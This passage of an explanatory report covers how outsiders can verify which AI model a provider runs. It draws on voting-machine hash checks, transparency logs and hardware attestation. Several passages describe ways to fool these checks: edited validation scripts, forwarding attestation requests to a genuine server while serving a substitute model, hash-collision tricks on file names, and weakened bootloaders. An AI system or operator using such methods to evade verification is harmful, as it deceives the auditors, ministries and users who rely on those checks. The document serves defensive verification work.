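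Appel and Greenhalgh also concluded that the commission certified systems without checking whether the validation software worked. The evidence for this is mixed. In 2012 the director of the certification programme told the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, that laboratories had to test these tools, but the office found that the commission had set no standard procedure or criteria for the tests. A test that covers only correct use would not show what happens when a file is missing.

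Counties had a practical reason to leave the work to the vendor. Douglas Jones, who once chaired Iowa's board of voting machine examiners, wrote in a comment on Appel and Greenhalgh's article that rural counties generally have no technical staff and must outsource nearly everything. He had suggested that small counties share an election office with real expertise, but nobody took up the idea.

### The 2024 re-examination and the current Texas rules

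In 2021 the Texas legislature required officials to check a sample of equipment before each election to show that nobody had altered the voting software. Keith Ingram, then the state's director of elections, explained how to comply in *Hash Validation Procedures for Logic and Accuracy Testing* (2022). He told counties to get the trusted hashes from the state or the federal commission, and not to use a comparison tool supplied by the vendor. The state would refuse to certify any system that could not produce a hash.

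Even so, after Texas certified the newer EVS 6.3.0.0 in June 2023, it received further ES&S documents that described comparing a system's hashes with ones made on the same system at installation. On 1 February 2024, examiners and federal officials met the company in Austin to go through the whole process. They installed the software from the laboratory's trusted build, hashed it and compared the results with the commission's hashes, and the check succeeded.

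The examiners also dealt with files that legitimately vary. One log file records the time of installation, so its hash never matches the reference. ES&S added it to a published list of "semi-static" files, which then had five entries, and a mismatch in one of these produces a warning instead of an error. The company first described the change as relevant only to Texas, but the examiners had it correct the documents because the same method applies in every state. In *ECO 1167 related to ES&S Voting System "ESS 6.3.0.0"*, Hurley (2024) recommended approval and wrote that the revised documents had settled his concerns about the source of the golden hashes.

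Another examiner, whose report was published with Hurley's, found that the process worked but still had weaknesses. The company's validation CD still contained hashes, although a vendor should not supply the values used to test its own product. The checking script was plain text, so an attacker could edit it to always report success. The examiner proposed converting the script into a form that is harder to edit. Publishing a hash of the script would arguably be better, because staff could then detect changes as well as impede them.

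The Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), a training course from August, contains the state's current instructions. The laboratory generates the hashes, the federal commission passes them to the state, and the state emails them to counties in an encrypted file and sends the passcode in a separate message. Counties must check their ballot-marking devices, scanners and tabulation computers on receiving them. Before each election they must also check 10 devices of each type or 5% of them, whichever is fewer.

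A county with 60 ballot-marking devices has to check only three. If someone had altered six of the 60, a random sample of that size would include at least one of the six about 28% of the time. A county with 1,000 devices has to check ten, and if someone had altered 100, the sample would include at least one of them about 65% of the time. The pre-election check is therefore good at finding a mistake that affects every machine, such as a wrong version, but much less reliable against an attacker who alters a few.

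If the hashes differ, the state tells counties to confirm that they have the right reference file, request a new copy if necessary, repeat the steps, and contact the vendor or the state for help. The list does not include taking the machine out of use. The course still covers EVS 6.1.1.0, the version Mechler examined. For ES&S devices, it tells staff to compare the hashes by running the vendor's scripts, despite Ingram's advice in 2022, though it also offers other methods, including a spreadsheet formula. The course tells officials to expect hashes of 32 characters, but the sample hash on the same slide has 64.

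### A check that runs on the machine it is checking

Even a well-run comparison depends on the software that reads the files. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, explains this problem in *Examination Report on the Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System* (2025), which covers a system from another manufacturer, Hart InterCivic. He examined the system for Texas in September 2025, judged its security good and recommended it with some restrictions, but wrote that even with the best design one can "never be 100% sure what software is in a voting system".

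The device starts up in layers. A program called the BIOS, stored in a chip on the main circuit board, starts a bootloader, which starts the operating system, which runs the application that counts votes. All but the BIOS are stored on a removable memory card. Each layer can interfere with the ones that start after it, so a check is only as good as the layers beneath it. Appel compared the methods available:

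| Method | Altered vote-counting application | Altered operating system | Altered BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check at each start | Detects it if the lower layers are intact | Detects it if the BIOS is intact | No |
| Hart's System Validation Tool, run on the device | Detects a wrong version installed by mistake, but not reliably an attack | No | No |
| Manual: remove the card and hash the application | Detects it | No | No |
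| Extended manual: hash the other fixed parts of the card too | Detects it | Detects changes since installation | No |

The System Validation Tool is weak against attackers because it is part of the software it examines. Someone who replaces the vote-counting program can also replace the tool with one that reports the hash officials expect. Hashing the card manually avoids this, but staff have to break a security seal, and handling the card risks damage or tampering. Hart's manual stresses those drawbacks, while Appel pointed out the tool's weakness. He recommended that counties choose at random which machines to check, but he did not recommend a single method for checking them.

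The extended method has a limitation similar to the one Mechler criticised. Each device encrypts its operating system with its own key, so the same software has a different hash on every machine. The county therefore has no common reference value and can only compare a device's current hash with its earlier one. No method covers the BIOS. Appel considers an attack on the BIOS very difficult for outsiders but less difficult for an insider at the manufacturer.

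### Paper ballots and risk-limiting audits

Appel proposes making election results independent of the software. Voters mark paper ballots by hand, officials guard them, and people check enough ballots to confirm the outcome. If the scanners miscount for any reason, the paper still shows how people voted.

A risk-limiting audit can check an election result without counting every ballot. If the reported winner did not really win, an audit with a 5% risk limit guarantees at least a 95% chance of correcting the result. It never changes a correct result. Older laws that require a recount in, say, 3% of polling places give no such guarantee, because fraud may have happened elsewhere.

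In one common form of risk-limiting audit, auditors draw individual ballots at random and keep a score that starts at 1. Suppose the machines report that the winner of a two-candidate race got 55% of the vote. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. If the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk limit, the auditors stop and confirm the result. Otherwise, they go on to count all the ballots by hand. If the reported winner had really tied or lost, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

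When the reported result is right, this takes about 600 ballots on average, however many people voted. With a reported share of 51%, it takes about 15,000, so Appel notes that a full recount can be less work in a close or small race. A more efficient form compares individual paper ballots with the machine's record of each. After the voter last sees the ballot, the scanner must print a serial number on it, with the numbers in random order so nobody can connect a ballot to a person.

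The method fails if the paper is wrong. Ballot-marking devices print the voter's choices, and studies have repeatedly found that most voters do not check the printout carefully. If the device printed the wrong name and the voter missed it, the recount would repeat the error. Appel therefore advises reserving these devices for voters who cannot mark a ballot by hand. Texas law requires risk-limiting audits, but as of his report in October 2025 the state was still running them as a pilot.

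### What applies to AI models

The auditor is the safest source for an AI model's reference hash and should compute it from the weights it tested. If a ministry instead hashes whatever its contractor first installed, it repeats the mistake in the ES&S procedure, and its checks will pass a substitute that was there from the start. If each server encrypts its disk with a different key, the verifier faces the same problem as with Hart's devices and needs a hash of the weights taken before encryption.

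Checking software should treat a missing reference, an unreadable file or a crashed program as a failed check. Mechler discovered the ES&S fault only because he forgot a file, but anyone could have found it by running the check with an altered file and then with no file. A company that checks weights as its servers load them can run the same two tests in minutes. If it uses dm-verity, it should also avoid the option that only logs corruption.

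AI operators will see harmless hash mismatches more often than counties do, because every converted copy of the weights produces one. Staff who see them every week will learn to ignore them, as ES&S expected its customers to do with the image file. This is another reason to keep a list of approved variants.

An AI model is harder to check without the vendor's involvement than a voting machine. A county has the voting machine in its office and can take out the memory card, but the customer of an AI service usually has no access to the servers. A hash reported by the operator's software is no better than one from Hart's System Validation Tool. Hardware attestation is meant to address this problem with signed reports.

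AI has no ready equivalent of the paper ballot. Voters record their choices before any software reads them, so a record of the right result exists apart from the machine. When an official asks a model to summarise a file or assess an asylum claim, there is usually no independent record of the right answer. Users can still catch some wrong answers without knowing which model produced them, for example by redoing a sum or testing computer code.

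Sampling would also give less protection for AI models than for elections, even with a good record. Fraud that changes the winner of an election must affect many ballots unless the race is very close, so a sample of a few hundred can expose it. A substituted model could differ from the audited one on only a handful of requests, and a random sample of a few hundred answers out of millions would almost certainly miss them. The closest equivalent to a recount is to rerun a sample of logged requests on a trusted copy of the audited model. This can show whether the answers are consistent with the audited model, but not whether they are right. Someone other than the operator has to hold the copy and be able to trust the log.

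## How can outsiders know which version was published?

A reference hash protects people only if they all use the same one. A provider could give its auditor a model with hash A and tell a ministry that the approved hash is B. The auditor's copy would match A and the ministry's server would match B, so both checks would pass even though nobody audited the model on the server. Signatures don't prevent this, because the provider can sign both hashes. The ministry could ask the auditor, but the audit report may be confidential, and a provider with a dozen approved variants could say that an unfamiliar hash belongs to another variant. Posting the hash on the provider's website helps little, because the provider can change the page or show different versions to different visitors.

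Everyone therefore needs to read from one record that the provider can add to but not rewrite. Software engineers call this a transparency log.

### How a transparency log works

The best-known design, Certificate Transparency, deals with a similar problem on the web. A browser accepts a site as a bank's because a company called a certification authority has signed a certificate for it. If an authority gave a certificate to an impostor, the bank might never find out. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities enter certificates in public logs, and browsers can reject any certificate without evidence of an entry. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, note that logs do not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but they allow the bank to discover it. The same mechanism could log any kind of data, including model releases:

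1. The provider submits an entry, such as a signed manifest. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to including the entry within a set period.
2. The log software adds the entry's hash as a new leaf, or bottom value, of a Merkle tree that joins hashes in pairs. It puts a different byte in front of entries than in front of pairs, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.
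3. From time to time the operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed tree head fixes the log's whole contents at that moment.
4. To show that an entry is in the log, the software produces an inclusion proof, a list of the hashes a verifier needs to get from that entry to the root.
5. To show that nobody has rewritten earlier entries, it produces a consistency proof between an old tree head and a new one.

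In a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, a verifier needs 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree, to check that the log contains a manifest. The log supplies these hashes. The verifier hashes the manifest to get the leaf, then combines the leaf with the 20 hashes one after another. If the result equals the signed root, the manifest is in the log. The proof takes up 640 bytes, and doubling the size of the log adds one more hash.

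Suppose a log has four entries with root R, and the provider adds two more. The consistency proof is a single hash, h, that covers the two new entries. A verifier who kept R hashes R and h together and checks that the result is the new root. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the result would not match. Other sizes can take more, because the verifier has to rebuild both roots from shared hashes, but a log of 1,048,576 entries never needs more than 21 hashes.

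### Witnesses

An operator could still keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the auditor and the other to the public. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users have to treat a log as a trusted third party unless there is a further mechanism.

Readers can detect conflicting histories by comparing tree heads, since no consistency proof can connect two different histories. They can exchange heads among themselves or rely on witnesses, which are independent organisations that each remember the last head they approved. A witness asks for a consistency proof before it signs the next head, and users accept only heads with enough witness signatures. If there are five witnesses and users require three signatures, two conflicting heads need six signatures, so a dishonest operator needs at least one corrupt witness to sign both. If users require four signatures,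 the operator needs at least three corrupt witnesses, but the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, does similar work for WhatsApp, auditing each new version of the app's directory of encryption keys.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December also matter here because many logs sign their heads with the elliptic-curve schemes that Valsorda recommends replacing. Anyone who could forge those signatures could present a false head, although people who had kept their own copy of the log could still detect it by recomputing the root.

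### Logs that cover AI systems

Sigstore, the signing service that publishers can use for models, runs Rekor, a log that anyone can read. Each entry records the signature on a file or on a statement about a file, such as how someone built it. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a second version of the log, which began taking entries in October 2025. When a publisher uploads an entry, this version returns an inclusion proof, which the publisher should store with the file. It launched without witnesses, though Sigstore said they would follow soon.

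According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the company's AICR software records its signatures in the Rekor log by default, so nobody can make one and then hide it. But NVIDIA's instructions for checking its signed models use the company's own certificate and don't include looking up the signature in a log. A publisher that signs this way could sign two versions and show each to different customers.

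Apple built an append-only log into Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Its 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, promises to record the measurements of all code on these servers in the log, and to publish each software image within 90 days of its entry, or when the relevant updates become available if that is sooner. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers that can attest to running a logged release. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac list releases, check the log's consistency, download the binaries and boot a release in a virtual machine. Apple offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. These commitments cover the software, which researchers can run with demonstration models, but the items Apple promises to publish do not include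 the model weights.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware involved, meant to reduce the risk of supply-chain tampering. Apple says it will publish all the binaries for these data centres too, but it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

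Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, is closer to what the provider of a closed model would need. The app refuses to connect to a server without proof of an entry in a log run by Cloudflare. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026) lists five kinds of entry. Outsiders can inspect three of them, the server software, the revocation lists and the identities of authorised machines. The other two, models and system prompts, are private, so the public sees only their hashes, but contracted reviewers can examine the files under a non-disclosure agreement. Users can also export a Cloudflare-signed report of their own sessions, but this feature is off by default.

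Google opened a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed its transparency log, the T-Log. For the first release, Google relied on an outside auditor's approval of the design and planned deeper independent checks for later. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) quotes NCC Group's conclusion that the system limits exposure of user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". This exception matters for substitution because verifiers are often worried about the organisation itself.

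### Faults in Meta's log

The security firm Trail of Bits examined Meta's system before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes several faults that could easily recur in a log for government models.

Cloudflare kept more than one log for Meta, and the app did not check which one a proof came from. An engineer could have entered a malicious server image in an unmonitored test log, and the app would have accepted it. Proofs also never expired, so an engineer could have reused an old image with a known security hole. Meta fixed both faults, and its signatures now expire after 24 hours.

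Another fault resembled the one in the ES&S scripts. Servers checked private files, such as weights and prompts, against the log. When the consultants altered one of these files, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway. Meta fixed this too.

The way Meta hashed private folders caused a subtler problem. Its software hashed each file's contents, put the hashes in order of file name and hashed the result, but it left out the names themselves. Suppose reviewers approved a folder with one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones:

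| File in the approved folder | Contents | File in the altered folder | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| summarize_long_conversations.json | LONG PROMPT | ignored.json | LONG PROMPT |
| summarize_short_conversations.json | SHORT PROMPT | summarize_long_conversations.json | SHORT PROMPT |

Both folders have the same hash, but the altered one would make the server use the short prompt for long conversations. An engineer could also hide a harmful file under a name that the server ignores, wait for approval, then rename the files so that the server loaded it as weights. Packing the folder into a single archive and hashing that would prevent both tricks. The consultants listed this fault as unresolved, and Meta pointed to its code review and access controls as safeguards.

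Cloudflare also signed each state of the log separately, without linking it to the one before. It could therefore have given one reader a hash for a past date and later given another reader a different hash for the same date, and they would have had to compare every state to notice. Hess and colleagues recommended including the previous state's hash in each new one, so that readers with the same latest hash would know they had the same history. Meta replied that cheating would require two separate companies to work together. That is true, but the two companies have a contract with each other.

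### Rebuilding the server software

A logged hash shows that everyone has the same program, but not what the program does. Reading the source code helps only if the program was compiled from that source. With a reproducible build, anyone with the published source and the right tools can check this by compiling the source and getting an identical file, which reduces the need to trust whoever compiled the original. With voting machines, officials instead rely on a trusted build made by a laboratory. Making a build reproducible takes some care, because compilers often insert the date or a folder path, and different compiler versions produce different code.

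Meta's server images were not reproducible when Hess and colleagues reviewed them. Someone had compiled the bootloader by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. The consultants describe how one engineer could have replaced it with a version that checks only the first 4 bytes of the next piece of software's 32-byte hash. The altered image would behave normally in tests, so it would pass review and enter the log. The engineer could then vary a malicious file until the first 4 bytes of its hash matched, which takes about 4.3 billion tries on average and is feasible on one computer. The log would remain accurate throughout the attack. Meta has since introduced automatic builds that record the source of each file, and says it is working towards reproducible ones. Apple publishes its binaries and the source of some security-critical parts, so outsiders mostly have to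 study compiled code.

The approach also works for some steps between the trained weights and the server, such as packing the files with Tinfoil's tool and running the quantizations that Liu and Tsai reproduced.

### Why nobody can rebuild the weights

Training a large model again would take about as much computing as the first time, and it requires data that companies keep private. Even someone with both would probably get a different file. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. Chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, and the small differences grow over many training steps.

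In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on three types of NVIDIA chip and got identical results. They did the calculations at higher precision than they stored the numbers, and recorded how the first chip rounded some of them so that the others could round the same way. Anyone checking the training this way still needs the training data and has to repeat all the work.

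Proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets a verifier check a training run by repeating only parts of it. The provider saves the model at regular intervals during training, along with the data and settings used in between. The verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training in each from the saved copy at its start, and checks whether the result is close enough to the next saved copy. The verifier has to allow for rounding differences, which a forger can exploit. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues showed how to construct a false record that passed the check and took less work to produce than real training.

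A company could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that it followed the stated training procedure without revealing its data, but these proofs are slow to generate. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the largest models have many thousands of times as many parameters.

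For now, the practical substitute is a signed training record. During training, the provider logs hashes of the datasets, the code and some intermediate copies of the model. It cannot invent a different history later, and an auditor with access to the files can compare them with the log. The record may still be incomplete, because a provider that trained a secret loyalty into a model would leave out the dataset it used to do so.

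### What to log for a government model

The faults in Meta's system and the gaps in ordinary model signing suggest what a log entry for a ministry's model should contain:

| Item in the entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The service and environment, for example asylum casework, live system | Servers can reject entries meant for tests or for another service |
| A separate hash for each part of the serving configuration | Readers can see which part changed |
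| Approved variants of the weights | Staff have no reason to ignore a mismatch |
| Source code and build instructions for the server software | Outsiders can rebuild it |
| The auditor's signature on these same hashes, with the date and a hash of the report | The ministry and the auditor use the same values |
| Signatures from two separate teams at the provider | One employee cannot publish a release alone |
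| Expiry date and oldest version still allowed | Nobody can bring back an outdated release |
| Who may inspect the secret parts, and by when | Confidentiality does not postpone review indefinitely |

The auditor's signature most directly addresses the risk that a developer tells the auditor one thing and the public another. The auditor should sign only after computing the hashes from the files it tested.

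The log entry need not reveal a secret model. A plain hash is enough to hide privately trained weights, but a system prompt needs a salt, which is random data hashed along with it. The provider can put the salt in a file in the same folder as the prompt and hash the whole folder, so that the server checks the same value that appears in the log. A court or parliamentary committee that obtained the folder years later could still recompute the hash. The method that Hess and colleagues describe for Meta's private files includes no salt, so anyone who guessed the exact text of a short prompt could confirm it.

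A log of hashes shows how many models there are and how often they change. The names of its entries can reveal more. For example, one of Meta's published names indicates that the system receives a list of trending topics. An intelligence service might not want to publish even this much information.

### What a log can miss

A log records what a provider declared, so a malicious release can have a valid entry. Hess and colleagues describe the aim of Meta's system as "eventual transparency", meaning that harmful code may get in as long as someone is likely to find it eventually. Under Apple's rules, people may use a release for up to 90 days before outsiders can examine it. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta set a maximum delay and, if it has to keep a security fix quiet for longer, pay an independent reviewer to examine the change and publish the result.

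A provider can also leave a model out of the log. Apple and Meta make this difficult because their apps won't connect to servers that run unlogged software. Someone who receives a letter that a ministry drafted with AI has no app to make that check, so it has to happen inside the ministry. A provider could also log hundreds of slightly different versions, more than any auditor could test, and run the one it wanted.

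Finally, someone has to read the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) advises software maintainers to watch for releases under their names that they did not make. This works well against a thief who has stolen a signing key, because the maintainer knows which releases are genuine. It does not help if the provider is dishonest, because only the provider knows which entries to expect. An auditor or the ministry's security staff would have to compare every new entry with the list of audited versions. Sigstore removed the search index from the new version of Rekor, so for now they would also need to run monitoring software that reads all the entries.

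## How does a distant machine prove what it is running?

Asking a server for the hash of its weights is the simplest way to check which model it is running, but it is unreliable because the answer comes from the software under suspicion, as with Hart's validation tool for voting machines. An operator running a cheaper model could add a line of code that returns the approved hash whatever the server has loaded. In remote attestation, the processor instead hashes the software before it starts and signs the result with a key that the operator's software cannot read.

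### Measuring the software as it starts

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware protects from the computer's administrator. On AI servers it is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running on a real one, and the host software that manages it can normally read everything inside. With AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the host from changing it. The host still chooses which software starts inside, so an operator could put an unaudited model in a TEE. The verifier therefore also needs the measurement, which is the hash that the processor records of the software that started.

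Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide that the company updated in October 2026, describes how this works on its AMD servers:

1. AMD's security processor, a separate unit in the chip, hashes the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel (the core of the operating system), a small start-up program and the kernel's start-up options. The result is the launch digest.
2. The start-up program compares the main file system with a hash stored inside the program.
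3. Software in the file system checks the graphics chip.
4. The same software checks the container, a package that holds the server program, against the transparency log before starting it.

Any change to the first two steps changes the launch digest. Meta can update the container without changing the digest, so each report also comes with signed evidence from the log about the container.

Intel's processors keep a measurement of the virtual machine as the host created it, plus four registers for the later stages. Software can add to these registers but cannot overwrite them:

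new value = H(old value, hash of the next component)

If the firmware records the hash of an altered kernel before starting it, the kernel can add more hashes once it is running, but it is infeasible to find ones that return the register to its approved value. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the AI company's guide for customers, the registers cover the virtual firmware, then the kernel and operating system, then the server program and its settings.

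### One attestation, step by step

The usual vocabulary comes from an internet standards document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The attester is the machine that produces evidence, the verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict. A customer's program can be both verifier and relying party, as in this exchange with an AMD server:

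1. The customer's program sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. Software inside the TEE generates a pair of keys and keeps the private key in protected memory. It puts a hash of the public key and the nonce in the report data, a small field that software may fill in.
3. The security processor adds the measurements, firmware versions and security settings, and signs the whole report. It derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and from the firmware versions, so different firmware produces a different key.
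4. The customer's program follows the certificates from the signing key up to AMD's root key, of which it already has a copy, and checks that AMD has not revoked any of them.
5. It compares the firmware versions with a minimum, checks that debugging is off, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. It confirms that the report contains its own nonce and the server's public key.
7. It uses that public key to set up an encrypted channel and sends the request.

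On Intel hardware, a small Intel program called the quoting enclave, which itself runs inside a TEE, signs the report with a key that another Intel key certifies (*EnclaveX*, 2026).

Each check blocks a different way of cheating:

| Check | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Someone who broke into a TEE once can replay its old report and stolen keys indefinitely |
| Signature and certificates | Any program can write a report that contains the approved hashes |
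| Revocation | The verifier accepts a key that the chip maker has withdrawn, perhaps because someone extracted it |
| Firmware version | An attacker can run old firmware with known security holes on a genuine chip |
| Debug setting | The host may be able to inspect the protected machine |
| Reference values | Any software on a genuine chip passes, including a server with an unaudited model |
| Public key in the report | The operator can show one machine's report and answer from another |

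Designers have left out some of these checks. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta's system originally used no nonce. It checked firmware versions but relied on the version the firmware itself reported, which compromised firmware could falsify. Meta fixed both faults before launch. The app now takes the version from AMD's certificate, and each report includes a nonce, a random value from the user's own connection.

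The last check in the table matters most for detecting substitution. An operator could keep one genuine server running the audited model, forward every attestation request to it, and answer users from a cheaper model elsewhere. A website certificate would not reveal this, because the operator holds the certificate for both machines. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same trick as a way to steal private requests. The attacker reads each request and passes it to the genuine service, so the user gets the expected answer and notices nothing.

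The TLSLatch paper shows that it also matters which key the report identifies. Some systems use a long-lived key, and anyone who steals it can set up an impostor on an ordinary computer and present the genuine server's reports. TLSLatch instead attests the temporary key that the server creates for a single connection. It holds back the user's data until the check succeeds. For small requests, it took 57–66% less time than a design that puts one encrypted connection inside another.

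### Getting the weights into the report

The processor measures the software at start-up, before the server loads the weights from a disk that the operator controls. A plain start-up report would therefore be the same whichever model the server loaded.

Tinfoil solves this with dm-verity. The kernel enforces a root hash that is among the measured start-up options, so the attestation report identifies the weights before the server has loaded any of them. An operator who changed the root hash to load another model would also change the measurement. In Tinfoil's tests, the checks made loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer. The company can use one virtual machine image for many models, because only the root hash differs.

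Meta relies on its transparency log instead. Measured software in the virtual machine bundles the signed log entries for the models and prompts and puts the bundle's hash in the report data. This lets Meta release a new model without changing the launch digest, but the servers would also accept an unaudited model if Meta had logged it. The user's device verifies the attestation of only the first server it reaches, an orchestrator, which verifies the servers that run the models. Users therefore depend on the orchestrator's code to reject the wrong model server.

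Another option is a separate signed statement. In PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, measured code hashes the weights, tokenizer, prompt and answer. The code puts these hashes in the report data with the verifier's challenge and the graphics chip's evidence, and the processor signs the report. Anyone who later receives the statement can compare the hash of the weights with the hash of the audited weights. In tests of inference with models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, common operations took less than 11% longer than on the same protected machine without these measurements.

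All of these methods rely on measured code to check whatever arrives later, and they fail if some other file can change how that code behaves. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system read some settings after the measurement. An insider could have used one of these settings to load a malicious library, and the report would still have been valid. Meta now restricts the settings and rejects the dangerous ones. Adapters, system prompts and filter thresholds need the same protection as weights if the operator loads them after start-up.

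Attestation can also protect weights that a provider wants to keep secret. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a process in which the server downloads an encrypted model, and a remote service releases the key only after checking evidence from both the main processor and the graphics chip. This lets a provider keep its model off unapproved servers, but users cannot tell from this process which model answered them, because the operator could run another model that needs no key.

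### Attesting the graphics processor

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area has to include them. NVIDIA added support for this with the H100 generation. The GPU still receives its data and commands from the main processor. These have to come from a confidential virtual machine over an encrypted link, or the host could read or alter them on the way.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the process on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. NVIDIA fuses a unique secret into each chip. When the GPU starts, it combines the secret with hashes of its firmware to derive a signing key. A checking program in the virtual machine then follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a tampered driver cannot supply a false one, and it checks through an NVIDIA service whether the company has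 revoked any of the certificates. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 records, each holding the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. The program compares these hashes with signed lists that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. The driver and the GPU also establish keys for encrypting data sent between them.

The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings but not the model's weights, which the GPU receives later. To identify the model, a verifier therefore also needs the main processor's report, and must confirm that both reports describe the same machine. Otherwise an operator could pair a genuine GPU's report with a server that uses a different GPU.

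One way to connect the reports is to have measured software check the GPU and start the model server only if the check passes. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) does this with vLLM, and Meta's virtual machines shut down if the check fails. Users then need to check only the main processor's report, because it covers the software that checked the GPU. Another way is to put the GPU's evidence inside the main processor's signed report, as *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) proposes. The verifier can then check both directly, but needs software that can read both NVIDIA's and Intel's formats.

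An outside service can also check both reports. Intel's service accepts evidence from a TDX machine and up to eight GPUs in one request (Intel, 2026). It checks the processor's evidence itself, sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and returns a single signed token with both results. Intel warns that attesting the GPU alone does not give complete protection.

### Checking the evidence directly or through a service

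Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs AI models inside TEEs, uses both approaches. The customer runs a small program from Cohere, called a proxy, which checks the server before sending it any data. How it does so depends on the server's processor, as Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains:

| | AMD servers | Intel servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who appraises the processor's evidence | The proxy, on the customer's computer | Intel's attestation service |
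| Who appraises the GPU's evidence | NVIDIA's service | NVIDIA's service |
| What the proxy receives | The raw evidence | A signed token with the verdict |
| How the proxy knows it is recent | It sent the nonce itself | The token expires within minutes |
| Where the reference values come from | Releases that Cohere signs and logs publicly | The same releases, registered with Intel |

Birkholz and colleagues call the first arrangement the background-check model, after the checks employers run on job candidates. They call the second the passport model because the machine gets a document from an authority and shows it to others.

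Checking directly gives the customer the original evidence and removes one intermediary, but the customer's software must parse AMD's report format and keep its certificates up to date. With a token, the proxy mainly has to check Intel's signature, the expiry time and the policy result, but an error or a break-in at Intel's service could produce a false verdict. Intel also offers evidence that the service ran unmodified code inside Intel's own TEEs. Both routes depend on NVIDIA's service. If it is unavailable, Intel issues no token for the combined evidence, which would be a problem on a network with no outside connection. Intel can run the GPU check locally, but that still requires reference lists and revocation data from NVIDIA.

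Customers verifying Cohere's AMD servers rely on Microsoft's code as well as AMD's processor. The servers run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the hardware's launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft firmware. That firmware runs a virtual security chip, which records the kernel and the start-up options, among other things.

Cohere's app also shows customers a green shield. Unlike the proxy's check, the shield is not tied to the customer's own connection, so Cohere warns that it is not proof.

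A customer worried that Cohere itself might substitute the model needs to know where the reference values come from, because Cohere writes the proxy and publishes the approved measurements. It also publishes the server software and builds it reproducibly, so outsiders can check that the measurements match the source code. Cohere lists the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy among the measured items, but does not explicitly list the model's weights. A ministry would need to confirm that the approved measurements uniquely identify the weights, and then get the expected hash from its auditor.

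### What a valid report supports

A report that passes every check shows only that, after the verifier sent its nonce, a genuine chip signed evidence about a protected virtual machine that had started with the measured software and settings, and that software in that machine held the private key for this connection. If the measurement also includes a root hash for the weights and the kernel enforces it, the report shows that the server could load only those weights from the disk the hash covers.

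The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine may have recorded the signed values long before. A server that started three weeks ago can sign a new report today, but its start-up measurements still describe the software as it was at start-up. Those measurements stay the same even if an attacker has since broken into the running software. Meta restarts its virtual machines regularly, which limits how long such a break-in could last.

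Attestation also does not show that a model's answers are good. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a secret model to help score grant proposals. Attestation could show an appeals board that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on the proposal the applicant submitted, but not that the score was fair or that the rules made sense.

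Even the narrow claim rests on several assumptions:

- **The chip makers are honest and competent.** Anyone who controls a maker's certification keys could certify a fake chip. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) concludes that attestation moves the question of trust to the makers and verifiers rather than removing it. Outsiders cannot easily inspect the makers' work either. Gu, Valdez and colleagues had to piece together NVIDIA's design from experiments, patents and public code, because much of it is secret.
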